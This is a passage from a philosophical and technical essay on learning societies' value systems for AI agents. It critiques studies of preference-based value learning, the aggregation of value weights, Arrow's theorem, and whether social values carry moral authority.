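The groups' weightings are clearly distinct. Conciseness was 0.429, so even the two most similar weightings disagreed about roughly 43% of the pairs. The gain in accuracy was modest, from 80.7% to 84.5%, or about one more correct prediction for every three people. We would expect some gain even if there were no real groups, because the algorithm assigns each person to whichever weighting fits her best. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do not report how well the groups predict choices the algorithm had not seen. They could have tested this by learning each person's group from six of her choices and predicting the other three.

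The number of groups also depended on the researchers. The algorithm used as many groups as they allowed, up to twelve. Their index was highest for two groups, but they preferred three because two were hardly more accurate than one. That seems reasonable, but it means the study does not show that Swiss travellers fall into three natural groups.

### What the comfort score contains

With one weighting for everybody, the algorithm put practically all the weight on comfort. This result is hard to interpret as a finding about the Swiss because it is unclear what "comfort" meant.

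The researchers chose the three values themselves and defined them from the features of the routes, without asking the travellers whether they agreed. A faster route was better for time, a cheaper one was better for cost, and one with both fewer changes and more frequent trains was better for comfort. In 28% of the choices, one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, so the definition didn't determine which was more comfortable and the algorithm could rank them either way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may have exploited this freedom. The network for comfort could use all four features of a route, including its time and price, so in these cases a high score for comfort might simply have meant that people tended to choose the route.

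The study's perfect coherence score of 1 shows only that the networks learned the researchers' own definitions of the values. The same definitions applied to everyone, so the travellers could not disagree about what comfort is. The study therefore tests whether people weight values differently, on the assumption that they agree on what those values mean.

Insisting on these definitions reduced accuracy. When the researchers stopped increasing the penalty for errors in the value scores, a single weighting matched 89.5% of choices, but the scores for time then agreed with the definition in only 64.2% of comparisons. A model with no values, which treated the whole society as one person, matched 96.4%. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are more complicated than a weighted sum of simple values. They may be right, but the comparison probably exaggerates the difference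 between the models. The networks have roughly 2,700 adjustable numbers in total, and each traveller compared different routes, so a flexible model could partly memorise the answers. Researchers would need to test it on new choices to learn whether it better describes what people want.

### Groups of people or kinds of trip

The survey recorded why people were travelling, which the algorithm did not use. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues later compared these reasons with the groups. Business travellers made up 9% of all respondents but 23% of the group that cared most about time. Shoppers made up 8% of all respondents but 16% of the group that cared most about cost. The researchers take this as a sign that the groups reflect real differences.

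The result for business travellers is fairly convincing, since about 20 of the roughly 35 surveyed were in the group for time. The result for shoppers is much weaker. Sixteen per cent of 38 people is only six, and most of the shoppers were in the group for comfort.

A value is supposed to guide a person's choices across situations, but each person in the survey made all nine choices about one kind of trip. Someone might choose the faster train when her employer pays for the ticket and the cheaper one when she goes shopping on Saturday. So even with the better result, the data can't show whether the algorithm found lasting differences between people or temporary differences between their circumstances.

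A standard transport model divides the same people quite differently. Apollo's *LC no covariates output* (2025) describes a model with two hidden classes and no explicit values, which estimates that 51% of people belong to one class and 49% to the other. Its estimates imply that the first class would pay about 16 francs to save an hour and about 3.50 francs to avoid a change of train, while the second would pay about 44 and 12. By this measure, about half of the travellers are careful with money, whereas the value-based model puts only a tenth of them in its cost group. The results don't contradict each other, because the two models are used to answer different questions, but a designer who wanted to know how many Swiss travellers put cost first would get a different impression from each.

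Alternating between sorting people into groups and fitting a model to each group is not new. Apollo's *EM LC no covariates output* (2025) applies this kind of procedure to the same data. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues contribute a layer of named values, so that an agent can explain a prediction by saying that a traveller cares about comfort. The explanation's usefulness depends on whether the traveller would recognise what is labelled comfort in the model.

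### Whether train choices test ethical judgment

Choosing a fast train over a cheap one is not usually an ethical judgment. The traveller bears nearly all the consequences, and nobody would say she wronged anyone by paying an extra eight francs. Time, cost and comfort are values in the broad sense that people find them important, but they are not much like fairness or honesty.

A defender could reply that the algorithm doesn't depend on which values it learns, so it could also learn from doctors' judgments about which patient to treat first, and that trains are a convenient place to check that it works. I think this is a good defence of the algorithm, but it does little to support premise 6. The fairness of a rota is much harder to measure than a travel time, which everyone can read off a timetable, and people who disagree about whether a rota is fair often disagree about what fairness requires.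 Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a shared grounding may fail in some cases, such as multicultural societies. Ethical judgments also concern what people owe to others, and the survey didn't ask anyone to choose on another person's behalf.

A better test would ask members of a group such as Marta's to compare rotas that affect all of them. The researchers would ask each member which rota is fairer and which they prefer, and would have to let members disagree about fairness. Low coherence, which the algorithm can already measure, would then be an important finding about the group.

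### Good predictions from the wrong weights

A weight of 0.7 on time can be a misleading measure of how much somebody values time, as an example in Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' article on learning the value system of a single agent shows. A city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, so the city route's total is 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway's is 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. She therefore takes the motorway, although it is slower and she seems to care more about efficiency.

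The researchers warn that such results depend on the units of measurement. If we measured time in units half as long, the efficiency scores would double to −3.6 and −4.2. With the same weights, the totals would be −9.2 and −9.6, and the driver would take the city route. A weight therefore has no meaning apart from the scale of the scores it multiplies. A designer who asks people to rate the importance of efficiency and uses their ratings directly as weights could get the wrong choice even if everyone reported their values correctly.

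The single-agent method infers an agent's weights from its behaviour instead of asking for them. It first learns to score actions on each value from pairs of examples, in which an expert indicates how much better one example is than the other. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to search for the weights that would lead a rational agent to act as this one does.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this with simulated agents. In one simulation, firefighters balanced professionalism, which meant following good practice, against proximity, which meant saving lives above all else. The method recovered the weight they gave each value to within about 0.002 and predicted more than 99% of their preferences between randomly chosen courses of action.

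In the other simulation, drivers who weighted sustainability, comfort and efficiency differently crossed part of Shanghai's road network. The method again predicted at least 95% of preferences, but it sometimes found the wrong weights. For one driver, whose true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, it learned 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Roads that save fuel often save time too, so drivers who value sustainability behave much the same as drivers who value efficiency.

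This matters for the claim that an agent should know why people choose as they do. A model that attributes to the driver some concern for sustainability will predict her choices well on ordinary roads, but it might still recommend a slow electric bus that she would hate. The Shanghai data have the same limitation as Marta and Tomas's shared preference for a fixed rota, which was compatible with opposite reasons. Adding named values to the model doesn't remove this limitation, because researchers also need choices in which the values conflict.

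### Learning from sequences of decisions

In February 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended the social model to sequences of decisions. Judging each action separately could give the wrong answer, since a firefighter who stops to collect equipment may save more people ten minutes later. Each action receives a score on every value, and a sequence's score is the sum of its actions' scores. The algorithm learns these scores, the groups and their weights, and a policy for each group, which is a rule for choosing actions that serve the group's value system.

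The method first learns from an existing set of comparisons, much as the 2025 algorithm does. It then tries out its policies, shows people pairs of the resulting sequences, and asks which one they prefer overall and which better serves each value. It revises the scores and groups after each round of answers, and adjusts the policies throughout. The extra questions help because comparisons of poorly chosen sequences may reveal little about the behaviour people want.

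The researchers used two simulated environments. The first was the firefighters' building, with 15 simulated people divided among five different weightings. In the second, which had 28 simulated people and 14 weightings, a car had to reach its destination while keeping pedestrians safe and avoiding bumpy roads. The researchers compared the new algorithm with the 2025 one and with PbMORL, an existing method that learns several objectives from preferences but does not look for groups. They also trained a standard algorithm on the true scores, to show how well a policy could do if it didn't have to learn the values.

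| Agreement with simulated people | 2025 algorithm | PbMORL | 2026 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: overall preferences | 91.5% | 92.2% | 96.8% |
| Firefighters: professionalism | 86.0% | 86.3% | 96.7% |
| Firefighters: proximity | 85.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
| Car: overall preferences | 77.1% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| Car: achievement | 77.5% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Car: safety | 68.2% | 75.0% | 88.3% |
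| Car: comfort | 62.8% | 64.9% | 74.8% |

These figures come from comparisons set aside for testing, so they are better evidence than the train results. The new algorithm's main advantage is in learning what the values mean, especially safety. For the car, it is only slightly better at predicting overall preferences. Even the best method was wrong about comfort in a quarter of the comparisons, so a method can predict overall preferences well and still be inaccurate about a particular value.

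The results for policies were more mixed. In the firefighters' building, the 2025 algorithm's policies were useless because its scores did not work for behaviour it had not seen. The new algorithm's policies came much closer to the best possible results than PbMORL's. With the car, the new algorithm and PbMORL performed about equally well. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that only 47.1% of the new algorithm's weightings for the firefighters led to exactly optimal policies, compared with 40.8% for PbMORL, although most of the others were close. Results also varied between runs. Some groups had different preferences but the same policy, and the algorithm described the 14 weightings in the car simulation with only four to six groups.

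The larger limitation is that the simulated people satisfied every assumption of the model. They shared one grounding, had fixed weights and made comparisons consistent with a weighted sum. The experiments show that the algorithm can often find a social value system of this form when one exists, but they provide no evidence that real societies have one.

Real people would also find the questions exhausting. The published settings for the firefighters imply 400 rounds in which 11 people each compare 300 pairs of sequences. That is 1.32 million comparisons, or 88,000 for each of the 15 simulated people, and every comparison requires a separate answer for each value. PbMORL is more demanding in one respect, because respondents must judge by weightings they may not hold. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues agree that real applications will need far fewer questions.

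The firefighters' scores contain a mistake that illustrates another difficulty. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that evacuating people is less professional when the fire is intense and the firefighter knows little about the building. The formula for the professionalism of an evacuation is:

1 − 0.2 × fire intensity − 0.1 × knowledge

Knowledge is 1 when good and 0 when poor, so learning about the building makes an evacuation *less* professional. The effect is small and doesn't invalidate the comparison between algorithms. But every simulated person used this formula, and coherence measures agreement with what people say about a value, so an algorithm that reproduced the mistake perfectly would have perfect coherence.

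### What weighted sums leave out

Some reasonable preferences do not fit any set of weights. Suppose Marta's group considers three rotas. The first scores 1 for fairness and 0 for predictability, the second scores the reverse, and the third scores 0.45 on both. Someone who thinks neither value should be neglected might prefer the third. But if the weights add up to 1, the third rota always totals 0.45, while at least one of the others totals 0.5 or more. The algorithm would therefore have to wrongly describe this person as caring mostly about fairness or mostly about predictability.

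Fixed weights also can't represent someone whose priorities depend on the situation. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues imagine a driver who generally prefers efficiency but switches to sustainability in densely populated areas. A neural network could replace the weighted sum and learn more complicated preferences, but people would find it much harder to see what the model had learned. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest keeping the weights but letting them change under conditions that people can read, such as using one set in the city and another on the motorway. This looks like the better option for an agent that has to explain its decisions.

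Absolute duties are a more serious difficulty. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe their model as fundamentally consequentialist and say it contains no ethical imperatives. A good enough result on one value can always offset a bad result on another. This fits Ross's view that a duty can give way to a weightier one, but not the view that certain acts are always forbidden.

Suppose the agent that schedules help on Marta's street could tell the volunteers about the retired man's medical history without his permission. Telling them scores −1 for privacy but makes each of the next 50 visits more helpful, by 0.2 per visit. If privacy has a weight of 0.9 and helpfulness has 0.1, the loss is 0.9 and the gain is 0.1 × 50 × 0.2, or 1, so the agent tells them. Raising the weight on privacy to 0.99 prevents the disclosure if there are 50 visits, but not if there are 500. A weight of 1 would always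 prevent it, but the agent would then give no weight to helping anyone.

A designer can deal with this by excluding forbidden options before the agent calculates any totals. It is harder to find out which options people regard as forbidden. If Marta protects the man's privacy in all nine choices researchers show her, she may think that nothing could justify violating it, or she may give it a very large weight. Her choices would be the same in both cases, so the researchers would have to ask her.

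## Combining value systems when groups disagree

The mutual-aid group on Marta's street needs one way of sharing out jobs. Even if the agent that organises it knows exactly how each group on the street ranks its values, the agent cannot give every group its preferred arrangement.

A designer could combine the groups' value systems into one. This gives everyone some influence over a decision that binds everyone, without requiring the groups to meet. The designer could instead keep the value systems separate and treat each group according to its own, which avoids a compromise that represents nobody. The groups could also negotiate, which would let them trade concessions or change their minds and give them more reason to accept the result.

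### One consensus for everyone

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, look for the value system that is closest to everyone's. A number *p* determines what "closest" means. For the weight of a single value, their method finds the consensus *x* that minimises:

(Σ *w*ᵢ × |*x*ᵢ − *x*|^*p*)^(1/*p*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the weight that group *i* gives the value, and *w*ᵢ is the group's influence. The method also combines people's views about what each value means in practice this way.

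Suppose three equally influential groups on the street weight fairness at 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, and put the rest of their weight on predictability.

| *p* | Consensus weight | Distances from the three groups | Total distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1, 0, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Very large | 0.6 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

When *p* is 1, the method minimises the sum of the distances, and the consensus is the median, 0.3. Moving it to 0.4 would bring it 0.1 closer to the third group but 0.1 further from each of the other two. When *p* is 2, the method squares the distances, so large ones count for more, and the consensus is the mean. As *p* grows, the largest distance increasingly outweighs the others, and the consensus approaches the midpoint of the two extremes, 0.2 and 1.0.

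Lera-Leri and colleagues call the first result utilitarian, because it minimises total disagreement, and associate it with maximum utility. They call the last result egalitarian and associate it with maximum fairness, because it minimises the disagreement of the person furthest from the consensus. They compare this person to the worst-off member of society, whose position John Rawls thought a just society should make as good as possible.

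### Distance from the consensus and welfare

These labels are misleading for an agent that scores options with weighted sums. Suppose the group is choosing between keeping its fixed rota and having an app assign jobs once a week.

| Arrangement | Fairness | Predictability | First group's total | Second group's total | Third group's total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rota | 7 | 9 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 7.0 | 24.0 |
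| Weekly assignment | 10 | 7 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 10.0 | 25.5 |

A utilitarian who treats the totals as comparable utilities would add them up and choose weekly assignment. The agent makes the same choice with the mean weight of 0.5, by 8.5 to 8.0, but with the supposedly utilitarian weight of 0.3 it keeps the rota, by 8.4 to 7.9. If everyone shares the same scores, adding people's totals always gives the same ranking as using their mean weights, so *p* = 2 is the setting that fits Harsanyi's utilitarianism.

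Majoritarian is a better name for *p* = 1. If the groups voted on the weight, 0.3 would beat any alternative by two to one. The result also doesn't depend on how far away the minority is, since it would be the same if the third group's weight were 0.4.

Another problem with the fairness label is that people with unusual values are not necessarily badly off. In *Finding Our Moral Values*, Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025) recommend a very large *p* for decisions such as replacing stairs with ramps, which matter enormously to a few people. But the retired man with the bad hip might weight every value exactly as his neighbours do. He would then be no further from the consensus than they are, and raising *p* would not help him. To protect him, the agent would have to consider how much each option burdens him, as contractualists recommend.

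### Dutch energy policy and European religion

In *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (2024), Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues applied the method to data from 795 residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. In 2020, the residents had divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices in writing. Other researchers had used their answers to estimate how each resident ranked five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

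With *p* = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tied for first place. For *p* from 2 to 10, cost-effectiveness came first, nature second, and the other three tied. In the limit of large *p*, all five tied. The largest gap between a resident's ranking and the consensus fell from three places to two, and the average gap rose by at most 8%. This seems to be a good outcome for the minority, but the municipality cannot set priorities from a five-way tie.

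The results for meanings were worse. Each resident's table marked each value as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0) to each policy. With *p* = 1, every entry in the consensus table was 0, because no entry had majority support. In the limit of large *p*, every entry was 0.5. Only the mean was informative. It showed, for example, that 45.2% of residents connected leadership with the policy of having the municipality take the lead.

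Averaging can also produce a meaning that nobody accepts. In an example from Lera-Leri and colleagues, some cultures show respect at a funeral by wearing black, and others favour white. Averaging the two views could make both colours neutral. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest that people with opposed views first agree on a definition, or that designers split the value into separate ones. If "security" were split into "personal security" and "public security", people who disagree about guns could rank the two differently instead of arguing over what "security" means.

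The second dataset came from the European Values Study, a large survey. For each of 34 countries, Lera-Leri and colleagues used the share of people who called religion important as the country's degree of preference for "religiosity" over "permissiveness". This is a crude measure, since a religious person can be permissive. The table shows the consensus preference for religiosity, and a figure above 0.5 means that religiosity ranks above permissiveness.

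| *p* | Countries count equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| Limit | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, the order of the two values reverses between *p* = 2 and *p* = 3. The figure for *p* = 2 is an estimate of the share of all these countries' inhabitants who call religion important. Setting *p* to 3 therefore puts religiosity first even though, by that estimate, slightly fewer than half of them do. As *p* approaches infinity, population stops having any effect and the result is 0.58, halfway between Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22, so opinion in the other 32 countries could change a great deal without affecting it.

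The ethical meaning of an intermediate *p* also depends on the data. The consensus became closer to the egalitarian end than to the utilitarian end at a *p* of about 3 in the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 in the European data. Lera-Leri and colleagues sensibly advise decision-makers to plot how the consensus changes with *p* in their own data before choosing a value.

### When Arrow's theorem applies

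The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure for combining rankings can have every property we might want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their standard form:

- The procedure works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone ranks one alternative above another, so does the group.
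- The group's ranking of two alternatives depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no dictator, whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows.

If there are at least two people and three alternatives, no procedure meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second condition. Suppose one group ranks fairness first, then predictability, then privacy. Another ranks predictability first, then privacy, then fairness, and a third ranks privacy first, then fairness, then predictability. Fairness then beats predictability, predictability beats privacy, and privacy beats fairness, each by two to one.

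The theorem applies in full when an agent knows only how people rank three or more values, as with the Dutch residents' rankings. Averaging people's rankings, which is what *p* = 2 does, fails the fourth condition. Suppose three people rank fairness first, then predictability, then privacy, and two rank predictability first, then privacy, then fairness. The average position is 1.8 for fairness and 1.6 for predictability, so predictability comes first. If the two people move privacy to last place, fairness's average position becomes 1.4 and fairness comes first, although nobody has changed which of the two they rank higher.

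Numerical weights contain more information than rankings. Suppose three groups each divide a total weight of 1 between fairness and one other value. If one group gives fairness 0.9 and the other two give it 0.4, its mean weight is 0.57 and it ranks first. If the first group gives it 0.6 instead, the mean is 0.47 and it ranks second, even though each group's own ranking is unchanged. Averaging weights always produces a ranking, preserves any preference that all groups share, and doesn't let one group dictate the result. Arrow's impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out because the theorem applies to methods that use only rankings, while averaging also uses how much more people care about one value than another.

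Arrow left this out deliberately because, he wrote, it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen later proved that knowing how strongly each person feels does not help unless we can compare those strengths between people. Weights therefore avoid the theorem only if a weight of 0.4 means the same for everyone, which requires a shared understanding of the values, a common scale for scoring options, and some reason to treat people's weights as comparable. Requiring each person's weights to add up to 1 gives everyone the same amount of importance to distribute. That may be a fair convention, but it does not measure whether Marta cares more about the whole question than Tomas does.

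Another way to avoid the theorem is to give up the first condition. Duncan Black showed that majority voting works if the alternatives lie on a line and people like each one less the further it is from their favourite, so the groups can vote on a single weight for fairness without a cycle. *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau, 2014) points out that no arrangement of the alternatives on a line fits the three rankings that produce the cycle.

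### Separate agreements for separate groups

A single consensus can misrepresent a diverse society, so *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a method that lets people form several agreements and refuse any that would require too large a concession. Each person has an agent that represents the weight they give each value, their view of how well each option serves each value, and limits on how far either may change.

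1. The method links two agents if the distance between their value systems is within both agents' limits.
2. Each agent moves towards the agents it is linked to, while a second force pulls it back towards its owner's original position.
3. The method then checks the distances again, cuts links that are now too long and adds any new ones that qualify.
4. The second force weakens over time, until all the agents in each connected group share one value system. It is the one that maximises the sum of their utilities.

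An agent's utility falls with the square of the distance between the agreed position and its owner's position, and it falls faster for values its owner cares about more. In an example from the article, four friends rate the safety of travelling by private car on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings are 7, 3, 3 and 1, and the weights they give to safety are 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. The method divides each distance by 1 minus the weight before squaring it, so the second friend's rating counts four times as much as the first's. If all four joined one agreement, their shared rating would be about 3.1, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

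Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on 876 participants in the same Dutch exercise and on 36 countries in the European Values Study. They set the same limits on concessions for everyone, based on how far apart people's value systems were, rather than asking each person how far they would concede. As they loosened the limits, the number of Dutch groups fell from 45 to 8, then 3, then 1. The tightest limits produced one large group and left many people on their own. The researchers preferred the eight-group result, in which one group ranked becoming the country's sustainable energy provider as the best policy and another ranked it worst.

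With intermediate limits, the European countries split into two groups. The mainly Eastern European group, which included Italy and Portugal, leaned towards religiosity, and the mainly Western European group leaned towards permissiveness. The article reports that the more religious group was also more favourable to divorce and same-sex parenthood. The labels are probably reversed, because in Lera-Leri and colleagues' figures Georgia judges both negatively and Denmark judges both positively.

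In both datasets, dividing people into groups gave them substantially higher utilities than a single consensus did. A gain was likely because, as with the Swiss train travellers, using more groups nearly always improves the fit, and because the researchers measured success with the same utility function that their method maximises. The more useful finding is that eight groups gave nearly the same range of utilities as 45.

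### Decisions that groups cannot split

Separate agreements work well when groups can live under separate decisions. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could propose different policies in different areas. A chatbot can go further by adapting to each user. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three ways for language models to serve people with diverse values. A model could present a spectrum of reasonable answers, let users steer it towards a particular perspective, or give different answers in proportion to how common they are in a population.

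None of these determines which arrangement the agent on Marta's street should adopt. The agent could describe the case for the rota and the case for weekly assignment, but it would still have to decide who walks the dog on Monday. It could alternate between the two, but that would make the schedule less predictable, and two of the three groups care most about predictability.

Negotiation can produce a single decision. To predict or recommend its outcome, the mathematician John Nash proposed multiplying together what each party gains compared with having no agreement, then choosing the option with the largest product. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) describes Nash's solution as sometimes more utilitarian and sometimes more egalitarian. Suppose that without an agreement the street would return to its old free-for-all, which scored 2 for fairness and 4 for predictability. Each group gains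 5 points from the rota, for a product of 125. The gains from weekly assignment are 4, 4.5 and 8, for a product of 144, so Nash's method selects weekly assignment.

But the result depends on what people would have without an agreement. If the first group could hire private help worth 7.5 points to its members, its gain would be 1.1 from the rota and only 0.1 from weekly assignment. The products would be 27.5 for the rota and 3.6 for weekly assignment, so the rota would be chosen. Nobody's values have changed, but the first group now has a good alternative to agreeing. The retired man usually doesn't, so bargaining protects him poorly.

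Discussion can change what people think, which neither bargaining nor averaging can do. According to Abia Alonso and colleagues, it can reveal hidden arguments and help people agree on what a value means. But group pressure can distort it, and the same people might reach a different conclusion on another day. The Delphi method is a compromise in which experts answer anonymous questionnaires over several rounds, refining their judgments before someone combines them.

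### Exaggeration and membership

People who know how the agent combines weights may exaggerate their own. Suppose the second group reports a weight of 0 for fairness instead of its true weight, 0.3. If the agent uses the mean, the consensus falls from 0.5 to 0.4, which is closer to what the group wants. If it uses the median, the consensus falls from 0.3 to 0.2, so the group would have done better to tell the truth. If *p* is very large, whoever reports the most extreme weight has the most influence, so the setting intended to protect minorities is also easy to exploit.

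The decentralised method is even more vulnerable if everyone has agreed to wide limits. It cannot use a weight of exactly 1, because that would mean dividing by 0. If the third group reported 0.99 instead, a single agreement among the three groups would give fairness a weight of about 0.99. The other groups could protect themselves by setting tighter limits, but then there would be no single agreement.

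The result also depends on how much each group counts. Suppose the three groups contain 30, 8 and 2 households. If each group counts equally, the mean weight on fairness is 0.5, and the agent chooses weekly assignment. If each household counts equally, the mean is 0.26, and the agent keeps the rota. Lera-Leri and colleagues plan to combine value systems first within communities and then between them, which will require deciding how much each community counts.

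Some members may not take part. Abia Alonso and colleagues report that only about 6.5% of residents voted in Paris's 2023 participatory budget, in which the public helps decide how the city spends money. They suggest an intermediate *p* to correct for low turnout among poorer residents. This would help only if poorer residents' values were unusual among those who took part, and it would also boost any wealthy voter with unusual values. Giving more influence to the poorer residents who voted would be more direct.

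A formula for combining values cannot determine whose values to include. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Arrow's question arises only after someone has fixed the list of people and the alternatives. If that list leaves out the new family on Marta's street, changing *p* will not give them a say.

### Choosing a rule

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 articles and concluded that combining values itself involves value judgments. Different methods may benefit different people, and designers and owners may have more influence than users. Arrow also called his conditions "value judgments".

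Choosing a large *p* because it is fairer is open to a charge of circularity. The agent needs a rule for combining values because the groups disagree about how much fairness matters, and a designer who makes this choice has already taken a position on that question.

The designer could ask people which rule they want. Lera-Leri and colleagues hope to let each person choose their own *p*, but someone would then need a rule for combining those choices. Asking what people would agree to under ideal conditions does not identify a single rule either. Harsanyi and Rawls both imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own place in society. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) explains that Harsanyi concluded they would add up everyone's utility, while Rawls concluded they would put the worst-off first.

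A more promising reply is to narrow the disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes theorems showing that a rule is the only one that satisfies certain conditions. *A Story of Consistency* (2023) proves such theorems for the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. Both rules satisfy the same four conditions, including respect for unanimity and equal treatment of people, and differ only in which version of a fifth condition, consistency, they satisfy. People choosing between the two rules therefore only have to decide which version of consistency to accept.

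Designers can also check whether the choice of rule changes the result. Here the mean and the egalitarian consensus both favour weekly assignment, so people need not agree on which of the two is fairer. Only the median favours the rota. If every plausible rule favoured the same arrangement, the agent could adopt it without anyone deciding which rule is fairest.

When the rules do conflict, people can accept one of them without agreeing about values. Marta might vote for weekly assignment, lose, and still think that a vote was a reasonable way to decide. The circularity objection therefore does not refute premise 6, which requires only that designers can combine value systems well enough for an agent to act. But it does mean that a designer who reports a consensus weight of 0.5 for fairness should also report that they used the mean and counted groups instead of households.

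## Whether an agent should act on what a society values

Suppose the designers on Marta's street choose a sensible rule for combining values and apply it correctly. Their agent now has an accurate model of what the neighbours value, including the view that newcomers should wait a year before asking for help. Many philosophers hold that no fact about what people value can show, by itself, that anyone ought to turn the new family away.

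### Hume's gap and Moore's question

David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, adopt a modern version of his point from the philosopher Daniel Singer: no valid argument leads from wholly non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion. The word "relevantly" excludes conclusions with a normative part that the premises don't support. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of someone who starts from "Few people tell the truth" and concludes that either not everyone tells the truth or deception is ethical. The inference is valid only because the first half of the conclusion follows from the premise, which gives no support to the claim that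 deception is ethical.

Because of Hume's gap between facts and moral conclusions, the argument needs its moral premises, 2 and 5, as well as its empirical ones. But premise 5, that the values a society holds have moral authority, needs a defence. It can't be defended on the grounds that people hold those values, because that would draw a moral conclusion from a fact alone.

One could try to close the gap by defining "right" as "in line with what our society values". Premise 5 would then be true by definition, but premise 2 would no longer distinguish the values people hold from the values worth holding. G. E. Moore's open question argument, which he used against defining "good" as "pleasant", also counts against this definition. We can grant that a society values something and still sensibly ask whether it is right, which would be odd if the two phrases meant the same. But this shows at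 most that the phrases differ in meaning. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. Rightness might likewise consist in conformity with social values, but that would need an argument.

Kim and colleagues accept that adding the premise that machines ought to have our values makes the argument valid, but they ask what justifies that premise. They also point out that most people cheat a little, and that people do not want to have all the values they observe in others. These are better objections to copying behaviour than to modelling values, since an agent that learned from what people approve of could be more honest than they are. Learning from approval is harder to defend when a society sincerely approves of something terrible.

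### A village divided by caste

Suppose an agent allocates houses in a village to 80 higher-caste households and 20 lower-caste ones. The villagers value what they call order, and agree that a layout is more orderly if the castes live apart. A designer who used Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method would find that the villagers share a grounding for this value, and coherence could be perfect. If the agent acted on the resulting scores, it would segregate the village.

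Counting everyone's preferences doesn't reliably prevent this. Suppose 80 higher-caste households each prefer separate housing by 3 points, and 20 lower-caste households each prefer mixed housing by 8. Separate housing wins by 240 points to 160. A rule that protected whoever had most to lose would choose mixed housing, but that rule can also fail. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may become reconciled to having little. If the lower-caste households have come to prefer mixed housing by only 2 points, this rule also chooses separate housing.

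In a slave-holding society, the model might leave out the enslaved altogether, because its designer would probably consult only the people whom the society recognised as members. Kim and colleagues recall that a Pennsylvania constitutional convention in the 1830s voted by 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. An agent that took its values from that majority would have learned to exclude them.

The argument is for agents to model social values, not obey them, so the village agent could use its model to predict who might harass a lower-caste family, warn the family, and still allocate the houses by lottery. That would be much better, but the designer would need a reason to choose the lottery and could not get one from the villagers' dominant ranking.

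### Votes about unavoidable crashes

Moral Machine is a website on which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot avoid killing someone. The choices set passengers against pedestrians, the young against the old, and people of high social status against people of low status. By 2018, the site had collected more than 30 million responses from over 180 countries. Its creators took care to present the results as a description of people's opinions. However, LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) note in *Metaethical Perspectives on "Benchmarking" AI Ethics* that several of them also proposed a voting-based system for making ethical decisions.

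That system uses the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher people rank it. Kim and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind it as an argument with two premises. The first is that people's rankings give the most points to saving the passenger, and the second is that the option with the most points is the right one. It follows that saving the passenger is right. The argument is valid, but the second premise is doubtful, because it would make it right to deny Black men the vote whenever that option got the most points.

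LaCroix and Luccioni object to using the responses as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems. A high score would show that a car's decisions match average opinion, but its manufacturer could advertise it as more ethical than a competitor's. They also argue that moral dilemmas have no right answers to mark a machine against, because philosophers design them to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions.

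This last point is too strong for some of the website's questions. Few people would struggle to choose between a child and a dog, and many would say that social status should not count. If most respondents had chosen to spare executives over homeless people, we would think worse of the respondents and no better of the policy, because we would be judging the vote by a standard that did not come from it.

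Voting is easier to defend where no answer is clearly right. Self-driving cars have to follow some policy, and a vote may be a fair way to choose one. A vote gives people a reason to accept the policy but does not show that the losing side was morally mistaken.

### Principles that constrain learned values

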